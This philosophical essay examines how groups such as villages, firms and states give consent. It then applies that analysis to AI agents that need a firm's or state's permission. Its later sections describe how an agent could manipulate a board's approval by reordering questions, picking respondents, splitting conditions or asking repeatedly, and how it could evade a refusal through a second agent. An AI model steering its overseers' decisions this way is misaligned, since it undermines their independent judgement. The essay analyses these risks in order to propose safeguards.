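People normally have a duty not to drill into someone else's teeth, drive their car or read their medical file. Healey (2022) explains in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that voluntary and informed consent releases others from such a duty, so the act no longer wrongs the person who consented. The release covers only what others owed to that person. If Maria lends Tom her car, he doesn't wrong Maria by driving it, but he would still wrong a pedestrian by driving it drunk.

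Consenting to something is different from wanting it. Maria might be delighted for Tom to take her car, but if he takes it when she has never said so, most people would think he took it without permission. She might also agree to lend it to him while hoping he will change his mind.

Most philosophers explain the power of consent by its value for autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. Consent lets us make exceptions to the rights that keep other people out, as we must to have a haircut or an operation. Healey thinks this explanation is incomplete. Suppose Maria's car had an unbreakable lock that opened only when she wished. She would control who drove it even if Tom tried the door every night and didn't care about her permission, yet something would be badly wrong between them. Healey concludes that consent also matters because two people can share an understanding that each treats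 the other's permission as a limit on what they may do.

Neither explanation fits groups easily. A village has no life apart from its villagers' lives, so it is unclear whose autonomy its consent protects. Healey's own account is mainly about friends, lovers and other close relationships, and a village and a construction company don't have that kind of relationship.

Groups also divide roles that a single person combines. Maria owns the car, decides whether to lend it and bears the loss if Tom crashes it. A village may own a pasture, while five councillors decide whether a company can flood it and a dozen families lose their grazing. This makes it harder to tell whether consent is informed and voluntary. If only the councillors studied the engineers' report, was the village informed? If the company bribed a councillor whose vote made no difference, did the village consent freely?

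The council could also face the discursive dilemma. Like the employees voting on their pay sacrifice, it could accept by majority vote each condition it had set for allowing a dam, although every councillor opposes the dam itself. Whether the village has consented then depends on whether its procedure decides the matter by the votes on the conditions or by a vote on the dam.

### Three readings of one dam

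*Group consent* (Deplazes-Zemp, 2018) distinguishes corporate, collective and participatory interpretations of a group's consent. Each would require something different of the company that wants to build the dam.

The corporate reading treats the group as an entity that may have moral standing. The company needs the village's own answer, a corporate attitude in List's sense, so it should find out how the village makes such decisions and ask it to make one. If the council has power over the pasture, a vote of three to two is enough, and a petition against the dam matters only if the village's rules give petitions some force. This reading offers little to people who are affected but not organised, such as fishermen from scattered hamlets downstream.

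The collective reading focuses on what the group does for its members. The pasture may be where villagers work together and hold their yearly fair, and flooding it might scatter neighbours who look after one another's children. Suppose the company avoids the council and buys the houses one at a time. Every seller consents to their own sale, but as people leave, the school and then the shop close, and the last households sell because there is little left to stay for. On the collective reading, the company has bypassed a consent that it needed, because nobody agreed to the end of the village. A council vote would not necessarily fix this if the councillors had ignored what the villagers stood to lose.

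The participatory reading emphasises the decision procedure, so the company has to involve the affected people at various stages. They might help to choose the site before anyone draws up plans, then discuss the dam's height, compensation and water monitoring. The fishermen can take part without having a council. But people can take part in a decision without being able to refuse it. If the company listens to everyone at every stage but would have built the dam whatever they said, it has consulted them without obtaining their consent. Participation amounts to consent only if at some point a "no" would stop the project or change it.

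A careful company could try to satisfy all three readings, but it has to choose among them when the council approves the dam and most villagers expect it to destroy their community. That choice depends on why a group's consent matters.

### Does a group have rights of its own?

The corporate reading would be easiest to defend if a company could wrong the village itself, over and above the villagers. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) doubts that groups can be wronged in this way, although he thinks they can be responsible for what they do. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List argues that a group can itself be responsible if it can make moral judgments and act on them,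 has access to the relevant information and controls its choices. One might expect that an agent that can do wrong could also be wronged.

List resists this by distinguishing two kinds of rights. A *non-derivative* right rests on the moral status of whoever holds it, as human rights are usually thought to do. A *derivative* right rests on its usefulness for something else that matters. Doctors, for example, have special rights at work because these serve society's interests. List readily accepts that groups have derivative rights, since firms and universities could not do their work without owning property, hiring staff and making contracts. He denies that groups have non-derivative rights, because he thinks they do not matter in themselves.

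List proposes that nothing matters in itself unless it has at least the potential for consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that thing. He rejects three other criteria. Membership of the human species would exclude animals, agency would include self-driving cars and BP, and the capacity for moral judgment would include some companies but exclude the great apes. Members of a group have experiences, but he sees strong reasons to think that the group itself has none. Consciousness seems to require dense, rapid feedback of the kind found in the human cortex, and no existing organisation connects its members in that way. List allows that a group might be conscious in the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment, in which each person in China acts as one neuron in a brain.

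The science of consciousness is not settled enough to support this argument. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has even argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. But questions about consent require only the weaker claim that nobody has given the company a good reason to believe that flooding the pasture would hurt the village in addition to the people who live there.

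If so, the village's say over its pasture must derive from people's interests. A council can serve those interests by bargaining for everybody, whereas the company could play households off against one another if it dealt with them separately. The company also gets a single answer it can plan around. These benefits support giving the village a say in general, but not every decision it makes. List likewise justifies groups' rights on the ground that the system they belong to serves society's interests "by and large". The council's consent can therefore count even when it is a mistake, just as a doctor keeps the right to practise after one wrong diagnosis.

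A derivative right is only as strong as the interests that justify it. List applies this test to *Citizens United*, in which the US Supreme Court extended certain free-speech rights to corporations. In his view, their legal personhood alone does not justify the extension. It would have to serve human society, and he calls the claim that it does contentious at best.

The village could fail the same test. A city of a million people might gain much more from cheap electricity than two hundred villagers would lose. If the village's right to refuse rests on the interests of society as a whole, the city can argue that the village should not have it. One could instead base the right on the interests of the group's own members, which is closer to the collective reading. The city's gains might still justify overriding a refusal, but they would not affect whether the village was entitled to refuse.

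### The villager who votes no

Suppose Ines, one of the villagers, opposes the dam and her side loses the vote. The reservoir would cover both the common pasture and her house.

If the village has rights of its own, it owns the pasture and can let the company flood it. Ines then has no complaint beyond having lost the argument, much like a shareholder whose company sells an office she liked. If the village's say instead derives from its members' interests, someone owes Ines an explanation of why the vote binds her. The best one is probably that she benefits from a procedure under which every villager sometimes loses. That explanation is much weaker if she always loses, had no vote, or will suffer most of the harm. She might then have a claim to compensation, or to a stronger say than neighbours who would lose nothing.

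The house raises a different problem, because Ines never handed over her rights in it. On the view that groups have rights of their own, the village can release the company from duties owed to the village, but the duty not to flood Ines's home is owed to her, so even a vote of two hundred to one would not waive it.

If only the total of members' interests mattered, the other villagers' gains could outweigh Ines's loss, and the council could give her house away. A defender of the view based on members' interests therefore has to add that Ines's right protects *her* interest, and that a benefit to her neighbours does not release anyone from a duty to her. The state may have the power to buy her house compulsorily, and may have good reason to use it. But using it would override her refusal, and it would be misleading to call this her consent, or the village's consent on her behalf.

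People can hand over such rights in advance. If Ines had joined a housing cooperative whose rules let two thirds of the members sell all the buildings, she could hardly object that nobody had asked her about her own flat. But most people are born into their villages and states, so it is harder to show what rights, if any, they have handed over.

### Who may speak for a group

Lawyers have had to say what counts as a group's consent without settling whether groups have minds or moral standing. Their rules for companies, states and indigenous peoples all direct outsiders mainly to the group's institutions rather than to its members' opinions. The rules usually protect people who reasonably rely on appearances, although those on indigenous peoples are an important exception. All three bodies of law also set limits that a group's institutions cannot waive.

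In the law of agency, an *agent* acts for another person or organisation, the *principal*. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. An agent has *actual authority* to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. A property manager whose board has told her to renew a lease has actual authority to sign it, whatever the firm's shareholders or staff think.

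States consent in a similar way. Under Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state to a treaty without showing any document. Other representatives normally need "full powers", a document from the competent authority that names them. Under Article 8, the signature of someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Neither article makes the state's consent depend on whether most citizens support the treaty.

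The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, addressed consent more generally in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 20, which resembles the philosophical account of consent, a state that validly consents to another state's act is not wronged by it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. For example, a government that lets foreign airliners cross its airspace has not agreed to aircraft carrying troops.

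The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that who can give consent depends on the matter. Only the head of an embassy, for example, can let the host country's officials enter the building. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, the question arose whether a regional authority could agree to this or only the central government. The Commission points out that such a question isn't settled by showing that the regional authority's acts count as acts of the state. A state may have to answer for a governor who mistreats foreigners, although the same governor has no power to invite in a foreign army. A group can therefore be responsible for what an official does even when that official cannot consent on its behalf.

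The commentary also requires that a state actually express its consent. Nobody may presume consent on the ground that the state would have agreed if asked, even if that prediction is accurate. But conduct can sometimes express consent. In 1911 an arbitral tribunal held that France had implicitly consented to the British arrest of a man named Savarkar on French territory, because a French gendarme had helped the British. One gendarme's help seems a weak basis for a nation's consent, and it fits awkwardly with the Commission's requirement that consent be "clearly established".

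For indigenous peoples, the central text is the UN declaration on their rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Lupin and Townsend examine two of its articles in *Indigenous collective Rights to Consultation and representative Speech*. Article 18 gives these peoples a right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Article 19 requires states to consult them in good faith "through their own representative institutions" to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to laws and administrative measures that may affect them. An expert body that advises the UN on these rights concluded in 2018 that individual members can neither hold nor exercise the right to such consent. Article 19 obliges states to seek consent but does not specify what must happen if a people refuses, so it does not resolve the difficulty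 with the participatory reading.

Lupin and Townsend warn against confusing a spokesperson with other people who talk about a community. An anthropologist can describe what the villagers think, one villager can give an insider's view of the dam, and a charity can argue for the villagers' interests. All of this may be useful to the company, but none of it commits the village to anything. To speak for the village, a person must have its authorisation and take on the role knowingly and willingly. By this standard, a survey in which every villager favoured the dam would give the company very good information about the village, but not the village's consent.

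### When the spokesperson lacks authority

Outsiders often cannot check what a group has authorised. The law of agency therefore recognises *apparent authority*, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal communicated. Suppose a firm's property manager signs a five-year lease. The table applies the American rules to different versions of this case.

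| What happened before the signing | Where the firm stands |
|---|---|
| The board told the manager to sign | Bound, through actual authority |
| The board had presented her to the landlord as the person who signs its leases, then privately told her to stop | Bound, through apparent authority |
| The firm dismissed her, but the landlord had no reason to suspect it | Bound, because apparent authority can outlast actual authority |
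| A stranger posed as the manager, and the firm knew the landlord was spending money in that belief but did nothing | Liable to the landlord for failing to correct the belief |
| A stranger posed as the manager, and the firm neither knew nor helped to cause the mistake | Not bound |

The stranger's own claims count for nothing, however convincing they are, because apparent authority has to come from the principal.

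British company law protects outsiders even more firmly, because directors can bind a company to a deal that its own rules forbid if the other party acts in good faith. Under section 40 of the Companies Act, in the part headed *A company's capacity and related matters*, someone who deals with a company in good faith can treat the directors' powers as free of any limit in the company's constitution, and has no duty to ask about them. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* confirm that the outsider need not worry about whether the company is following its constitution.

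States can escape their agreements a little more easily. Under Article 46 of the United Nations convention, a state can invoke a breach of its internal rules on who may conclude treaties to invalidate its consent, but only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state that followed normal practice and acted in good faith. Suppose a constitution requires parliament to approve treaties. If the approval was defective because a clerk miscounted the members present, other states could hardly have known, and the treaty should stand. If the foreign minister signed away a province the day after parliament had publicly voted against it, the state would have a much better case.

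Under Article 47, an envoy who ignores a specific restriction on his authority still binds the state, unless the state told the other negotiating states about the restriction beforehand. Under Article 45, a state that discovers a defect in its consent and then acts as though the treaty were valid loses the right to object.

These rules are weaker evidence about the nature of group consent than they may seem. The firm whose manager ignored the board's private order never decided to take the lease. The law holds the firm to the lease because the firm could have warned the landlord, and it would be unfair for the landlord to suffer for the firm's silence. The rule determines who bears the loss from a misunderstanding. A landlord who knew about the order would not be protected, and would have no good reason to think the firm had agreed.

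The position of indigenous peoples is different because an outsider often has to check whether a group's apparent representatives can speak for it. Before conducting seismic surveys off the South African coast, Shell met several traditional monarchs and their advisers. Coastal communities challenged the surveys in court. According to Lupin and Townsend, the court found that Shell had simply assumed that the monarchs spoke for their subjects, although even as leaders they could do so only after the community had reached a consensus.

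South Africa's history is a strong reason for this stricter approach. The apartheid government removed traditional leaders and put communities under chiefs who answered to the state. If such a chief appears to have authority, that appearance comes from the government, not the community. So even under the logic of the American rules, it would be odd to hold the community to what he says.

Lupin and Townsend nevertheless think that a state must accept a people's authorised spokesperson even if women had no part in the choice. They compare this with a company whose board has few women, since the state could not simply replace that board with its own. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because a shareholder can sell her shares far more easily than a woman can leave her people. If a group's say comes from its members' interests, shutting out half the members weakens its claim to speak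 for them. That does not mean a government or an oil company should pick someone else, and Lupin and Townsend are right to be suspicious of outsiders who offer to.

They are similarly firm about communities too divided to authorise anyone. The state cannot claim to have consulted such a community by talking to its factions separately, so consultation has to wait until the community resolves the conflict. This prevents a developer from choosing the friendliest faction, but it also favours any faction that is content for nothing to happen.

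### What a group's institutions cannot give away

A group's consent can be invalid even when the right official gives it. Under the United Nations convention, a treaty signature obtained by threatening a state's representative has no legal effect, and a treaty obtained by unlawful force against the state is void. If another negotiating state bribed the representative, the represented state can invoke the corruption to invalidate its consent. The American Law Institute has a related rule for agents who serve their own interests. A property manager who wants her firm to rent a building she owns needs the firm's consent, and she must deal fairly and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect its decision. At least in this case, the law requires a group's consent to be informed, much as it does a patient's.

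A state also cannot release anyone from duties owed to others. In 1931 Austria and Germany proposed a customs union that threatened Austria's independence. Germany had promised all the parties to the Treaty of Versailles that it would respect that independence, so Austria's agreement could not have made the union lawful with respect to the other parties. Similarly, when Ines's neighbours vote to flood her house, their vote cannot release anyone from duties owed to her.

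Other limits apply even if everyone involved agrees. A *peremptory norm* is a rule from which the international community of states permits no departure, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void. The International Law Commission lists the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, along with the right to self-determination. If a government invites foreign police to torture its prisoners, its permission does not make the torture lawful, even if it followed its own procedures. The prisoners cannot waive their rights under human rights treaties either, although an individual's free consent can affect how those rights apply, as when a medical experiment is performed on a willing volunteer rather than on a prisoner who had no choice.

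Most of these norms protect people from harms that their own government might permit. This makes more sense if a state's power to consent exists for the sake of human beings than if the state may give away their safety. Self-determination and the ban on aggression fit this explanation less well, since they protect peoples and states as such. But List could reply that these rights are also derivative, and that groups hold them because individuals are rarely safe or free in a conquered country.

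## Should an AI asking a firm or state for permission follow its procedure or its members' preferences?

AI agents can now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of those tasks require things that belong to a firm or a state. An agent that needs permission has to know whether to follow the group's procedure or its members' preferences when the two conflict. Philosophers did not develop theories of group agency with such requests in mind, so we have to extend those theories to apply them here.

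Suppose a city uses an AI agent to plan safer roads, and the agent asks a delivery firm for access to its vans' location records. Under the firm's rules, the board votes separately on whether access would be lawful, useful to the firm and secure, and the firm grants access if a majority says yes to each.

| | Lawful? | Useful? | Secure? | Grant access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
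| Director 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every condition passes by two votes to one although nobody favours the result, as in the employees' vote on their pay sacrifice. The agent could also ask the firm's data officer, whom the board has authorised to carry out its decisions on access, or poll the firm's 200 staff, half of whom are drivers.

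| Where the agent looks | What it finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's procedure | All three conditions pass | Yes |
| A poll of the directors | All three oppose access | No |
| The data officer | She applies the board's findings | Yes |
| A poll of the staff | 90 in favour, 70 against, 40 undecided | Depends on how the agent counts |

The officer's answer matches the result of the procedure because her authority comes from the board. If she refused because she personally disliked the project, the agent would have no permission to enter, but the city could reasonably complain to the board that she had not done her job.

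### The case for the procedure

The firm's judgment is what its procedure produces. The board chose a rule under which a director's overall opinion of a request does not count as a vote. An AI that treated the three directors' opposition as the firm's refusal would be using the conclusion-based procedure, which the firm could have adopted but didn't.

The procedure is also public, unlike an agent's reading of people's wishes. The minutes record a finding that access is lawful, and a driver who disagrees can challenge that finding in court or complain to a regulator. If the agent instead inferred the directors' wishes from their emails, outsiders would not know what it had concluded or how to contest it. The danger is greater when the inference favours the agent, because it could then take the records based on a "yes" that nobody had given.

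An agent that polls the staff still needs a procedure for counting their answers. Among staff with an opinion, 56% favour access, but only 45% of all staff do. Suppose 60 of the 100 drivers oppose access and 25 favour it. If the agent gives the drivers' views more weight because the records reveal their movements, the staff's answer becomes "no". Each way of counting is defensible, and the agent would be choosing among them after seeing the results.

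The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch offers a different reason for caution about preferences. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch wants to "treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences" when working out how AI systems and people should get along. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. His examples include a person's skin, a national border and the firewall around a computer network. On this approach, the agent should stay outside the firm's firewall because it separates the firm's workings from the rest of the internet, without first asking whether the directors want the agent kept out.

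This supports asking before entering, but it does not settle whose permission the agent needs to pass the firewall. An engineer with the password can let the agent in even if the firm has not authorized her to. Critch stresses that a boundary is not just a social norm, whereas the authority to admit an outsider depends largely on norms, including the firm's own rules. A commenter on the compilation objects that a surgeon rightly crosses a patient's boundaries, and a reply in the same discussion is that there is no conflict if the patient has consented. That seems right, but then an account of boundaries also needs an account of consent, which for a firm must specify whether consent comes from its procedure or its directors.

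### The case for the members

A firm doesn't feel harm if its records leak, but its drivers would suffer if strangers learned where they stop for lunch, and its directors might lose their jobs. If groups matter only because people do, as List argues, it seems perverse for an AI agent to follow the firm's rules when they lead to a result that the people concerned reject.

The wrong people can also gain control of a procedure, or it can go out of date. The chair might have chosen a security reviewer who approves everything. Or the board might have written its three conditions when the only people asking for data were researchers who wanted a single spreadsheet. An AI agent could combine records of millions of van journeys with other sources and work out which customers are away from home. If nobody foresaw this, the conditions may leave out what worries people most.

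The directors' opposition could therefore have two explanations. In the table, each director opposes access only because they think one of the three conditions is unmet. The board has already counted those doubts, so the opposition adds no new reason to refuse. But if all three directors are also uneasy about something the rules don't mention, their agreement is a sign that the rules need changing. It's impossible to tell from the votes alone which explanation is correct, but the directors could say.

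This argument does not clearly favour polling the directors, since the drivers and customers bear more of the risk. It gives the agent a reason to hesitate over the firm's "yes", but it does not give any poll the power to grant access. If the firm's procedure had produced a "no", the agent would have had no permission even if every employee had been in favour. The city does not wrong the firm by declining to use a permission, but taking data without one does wrong the firm, however popular the project is.

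The case is less simple if the agent works for the firm itself. An agent that refuses to release the records because the staff dislike the decision is obstructing its employer. It may have good grounds to refuse if release would expose drivers to serious harm, but the decision's unpopularity alone is a weak reason for an employee to refuse, and it seems no stronger for an AI.

### When a group overrides all its members

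An economist might find the firm's rule irrational. Under the *Pareto principle*, a group should prefer one outcome to another if every member does. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, examines when a group that decides by voting on reasons must violate this principle. His opening example, in which three judges decide a negligence claim, has the same pattern as the data request.

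The delivery firm could avoid the conflict by accepting a condition only if more than two thirds of its directors do, a supermajority rule like the one described earlier for courts. Under this rule, if all three conditions passed, at least one director would favour access. With three directors, the rule requires unanimity, so any director could veto a condition. A board of four could accept a condition by three votes to one.

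More flexible rules are harder to repair. Suppose the firm grants access to any applicant who meets at least two of four conditions: being secure, having a good reputation, paying a fee and sharing the results. Three directors might judge two applicants as follows.

| | First applicant meets | Second applicant meets |
|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Security, reputation | Security only |
| Director 2 | Security, fee | Reputation only |
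| Director 3 | Security, sharing | Fee only |
| All directors want to | Grant access | Refuse access |

If a condition needs two or three votes, only security passes for the first applicant, and the firm turns away someone every director would admit. If one vote is enough, the first applicant gets in, but so does the second, whom every director would refuse. Using different thresholds for different conditions, or giving some directors extra votes, does not solve the problem. Nehring proves that any rule that settles each condition separately will override a unanimous view among the directors for some combination of opinions, unless one director decides everything.

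The theorem applies whenever no single condition is necessary or sufficient for the decision, except in a few simple cases with fewer than five conditions, such as two out of three. It assumes that extra votes for a condition never cause the group to reject it, and that meeting another condition never counts against the applicant. Even if lawfulness were compulsory and "two out of four" still applied to the rest, any rule that always respected unanimous views about access would still let one director settle at least one condition alone.

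Dividing the work between specialists, as the court did when it left validity to one judge and breach to another, can have the same effect even when the rule is simple. Nehring shows that this can happen whenever entirely separate groups of experts decide two of the conditions.

A group can escape these results if it lets opinions about access affect its findings on the conditions. Nehring describes a rule that compares consistent sets of findings by the support for the least popular finding in each, and chooses the set where that support is highest. Under this rule, the board would refuse access to the van records, because no director favours granting it. The board would then have to reject at least one condition that most directors accept, but the rule does not settle which, because each condition has exactly one opponent. The firm could tell the city that it had refused, but not why. Nehring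 worries that findings reached in this way merely rationalise a decision.

### Self-interest and responsibility

Nehring does not think a group should always do what all its members want. He imagines two people considering an investment that will pay back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One thinks the first event 90% likely and the second 10% likely, while the other thinks the reverse. Each therefore sees a 9% chance of success and expects to lose money. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% and 50%, which implies a 25% chance of success and a large expected profit.

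If the two would split the profit, Nehring considers the case for the Pareto principle strong. This is *shared self-interest*, and insisting on the investment would be paternalistic, since both expect to lose by it. If they are trustees investing for a child, they have a *shared responsibility*. Their own wishes then carry no weight, and their estimates only inform the decision. Nehring argues that the trustees may rightly invest even though each, as sole trustee, would rightly refuse. He admits "an element of paradox here".

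His argument for the trustees depends on the evidence for each event being independent. Their separate estimates then contain all the relevant information, and their opinions about the investment as a whole add nothing. He also assumes that they already know each other's views, so further discussion would not reveal new information.

If three partners owned the delivery firm and were deciding about their own business secrets, they would share a self-interest, and their unanimous opposition would be a good reason for the firm to refuse. Directors who act for shareholders and handle information about drivers and customers are more like the trustees, so their opposition does not by itself show that the procedure has gone wrong. But the conditions are probably not independent. For example, the law may require good security, in which case Director 1's doubts about security are also relevant to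 whether access is lawful.

Suppose each condition had a 50% chance of holding before the vote, and each director has an independent 70% chance of being right about each one. After a vote of two to one in favour, there is a 70% chance that a condition holds. The chance is the same whether a different director opposes each condition or one director opposes all three and the other two favour access. Nehring is right that, on these assumptions, it makes no difference to the strength of the evidence which director holds which combination of views.

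But after three narrow votes, the chance that all three conditions hold is only 0.7³, or about 34%, so the firm's "yes" is more likely to be wrong than right. That chance would pass 50% only if each director were right at least about 80% of the time. A careful agent should therefore consider how narrow the votes were, as well as how many directors dislike the result.

Nehring's paper is about how a group should decide, and its conclusions don't entitle an outsider to correct a group that decides badly. If the three partners have adopted a rule that works against their own interests, they should change it, and the agent should do no more than point out the problem.

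### Mixed rules

One compromise is for the agent to enter only if the board's procedure gives a "yes" and the directors' own opinions meet some further test. Three directors can hold 512 combinations of opinions on the three conditions, and the board grants access in 64 of them. The table shows how many of those 64 approvals each test would block.

| Further test | Approvals blocked | Who gains a veto over access |
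|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nobody |
| At least one director favours access | 6 | All three directors together |
| Most directors favour access | 42 | Any two directors |
| Every director favours access | 63 | Any one director |

Requiring most directors to favour access amounts to replacing the firm's procedure. If two directors favour access, both accept all three conditions, so the conditions pass automatically and the votes on them no longer affect the result. Requiring every director's approval goes further, and lets one director hold out for an unrelated favour. The weakest test blocks access only when every director opposes it. If every combination of opinions were equally likely, this test would block about 9% of approvals, though directors who have heard the same evidence will probably agree more often than this assumes.

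Even this test gives the directors a power that the firm's rules withhold from them. The agent could instead return the conflict to the board and ask it to confirm its decision. This is the feedback procedure, except that an outsider points out the conflict. The board might add a condition, ask for stronger encryption or confirm that it meant what its findings implied, and its decision would then be the firm's answer.

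If the board meets only every three months, the city may lose a season's work on dangerous junctions while it waits for a decision. The firm also needs a default in case the board never replies. If the permission lapses by default, a chair who dislikes the project can end it by leaving it off the agenda, whereas if the permission stands, directors who want to reconsider have to act in time. A fixed deadline, after which the original decision stands, limits both the delay and the chair's power. It suits reversible decisions better than decisions about data, because a leak can't be undone.

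Under this firm's rule, returning a conflict to the board can lose the agent access but never gain it. If most directors favour access, every condition passes, so the board never refuses a request that most of its members support. The opposite holds for a firm that grants access when any one of several reasons is good enough. Each reason may fail by two votes to one even though all three directors favour access, each for a different reason. An agent that needs the data would then gain by sending the refusal back. A fair policy has to treat both kinds of conflict alike, and the firm should set it, since the agent has an interest in which conflicts the board reconsiders.

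I think a unanimous conflict is worth returning once, at least when the harm would be hard to undo.

 Repeated returns would let the agent wear the board down, and returning every split vote would make the board decide everything twice.

For a state, the same rule could do much more harm. Suppose parliament has authorised a health ministry to share hospital records, and polls suggest that most citizens object. Sending the question back could take a year. If every AI agent could suspend a law by citing a poll, the companies that run the agents would gain power over legislation that voters never gave them. But if a ruler has shut down parliament and signs every permission himself, his approval is poor evidence that sharing the records serves anyone else. An agent has better grounds to hesitate when a procedure shuts out the people it is supposed to serve than when its result is merely unpopular.

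### How an agent could choose its own answer

An agent that frames its own request can often get the answer its task requires without lying. Suppose the board considers four questions in turn, the three conditions and access itself, and skips any that its earlier answers have settled. Of the 24 possible orders, the firm grants access in the six that put access last. It refuses in the other 18 because the directors then vote on access directly.

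The agent can also choose which director answers each question. If it asks Director 1 about the law, Director 2 about usefulness and Director 3 about security, it gets three approvals. If it asks Director 2 about the law, Director 3 about usefulness and Director 1 about security, it gets three refusals. The directors answer sincerely and hold the same views in both cases.

Changing the wording can also change the result. If the board votes on whether access is "lawful and useful" as a single condition, only Director 1 says "yes", and the request fails. Splitting a condition can have the opposite effect. Suppose one director on another board doubts that the data would be safe in transit, a second doubts that it would be safe in storage, and the third has no doubts. "Secure" fails by two votes to one, but "secure in transit" and "secure in storage" each pass by two votes to one.

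An AI may be able to get approval just by asking repeatedly, and it can ask far more often than a human applicant would dare to. If a wavering board has a 20% chance of approving a request each time, and the attempts are independent, an agent that asks five times has a 67% chance of at least one approval.

As a safeguard, the firm should fix the questions, their order and the people who answer them before any request arrives. Requests should go through a single channel, and the agent should disclose every earlier request and reply, so that an officer knows when a colleague has already refused. Someone other than the agent should supply the evidence on security. Critch, quoted in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, says an AI should not interfere with its overseers' perceptions or thoughts in ways that weaken their ability to decide independently whether to correct it.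 The same standard seems reasonable for directors deciding whether to let an AI in.

Technical limits reduce the need to trust the agent. The compilation describes the computer scientist Mark Miller's work on systems in which a program needs specific permission for each thing it reads or changes. The data officer could issue a key that gives the agent access to six months of van records and then expires. One director's informal approval would not give it access. The agent could still persuade the board with accurate but one-sided arguments, so the directors would need advice from someone with no stake in the request.

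### What AI developers tell their models

The companies that build AI models publish documents describing whose instructions the models should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses the word *principals* for those on whose behalf Anthropic's Claude models act. The principals are Anthropic, *operators*, who build products with Claude, and *users*, who talk to it. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are.

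If the city deploys Claude to plan its roads, the city is the operator and the delivery firm is not a principal, so an email from the firm is information for Claude, not a command. The firm's refusal still matters because Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider the interests of people it isn't working for and to be honest with them. The firm's "no" is a fact about what the city may rightfully do, and its "yes" is evidence that someone has agreed.

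If the firm runs Claude to manage its records, the firm is the operator, and Claude should treat its instructions rather like those of a fairly trusted employer. Claude might still receive a message approving access from someone without the authority to grant it. The constitution advises more caution about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions to be more careful, so Claude would check a doubtful approval of the data request more thoroughly than a doubtful refusal.

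The chapter *Understanding Principals* in an unofficial online version of Anthropic's constitution says that the company's official processes for legitimate decision-making determine what it decides. By that standard, a poll of Anthropic's employees would not count as an instruction from Anthropic. Critics in Lawfare object that the constitution leaves ultimate authority with the company and says little about the implications for developers and users.

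OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source to settle conflicts between the company, developers and users. OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A ranking of this kind determines whether a developer's instruction outranks a user's, but not whether a board's findings outrank its directors' opinions when both belong to the same developer.

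Two passages in the new version are more relevant here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a rule that the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The model can point out what the user may have overlooked, but the user still decides. If this rule were extended to groups, an AI could not infer a firm's permission from its directors' likely views. The rule would also support telling the board about a conflict and letting the board resolve it. Mowshowitz also reports a new instruction not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent that was refused permission and then sent a second agent to a more agreeable officer would seem to violate it. Both extensions go beyond the quoted rules, which concern the people a model works for and not outsiders whose permission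 it needs.

### AI tools that draft a group's view

AI can also help a group work out what it thinks. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Participants write their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The participants then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. In experiments in Britain, participants tended to prefer its statements to those human mediators wrote.

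This is good evidence that AI can find wording that people with different opinions will accept, but not that the wording amounts to a group's decision. A statement can win general support because it leaves disputed questions open. The directors might all endorse a statement that the firm welcomes road-safety research but must protect its drivers, and still disagree about whether the van records are secure.

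The tool also still needs an aggregation rule. Its designers chose how to turn the predicted rankings into a winner, and a different voting rule could sometimes pick a different draft. A later system with more accurate predictions would still need such a rule, and even if it forecast the directors' votes perfectly, the directors would not have voted.

The delivery firm could use such a tool after the agent referred the conflict back to it. The tool might show that all three directors would agree to share the records if the city deleted the drivers' names, and the board could then vote on that proposal. The firm should run the tool itself, because otherwise the agent seeking the records would draft the statement of what the board thinks.
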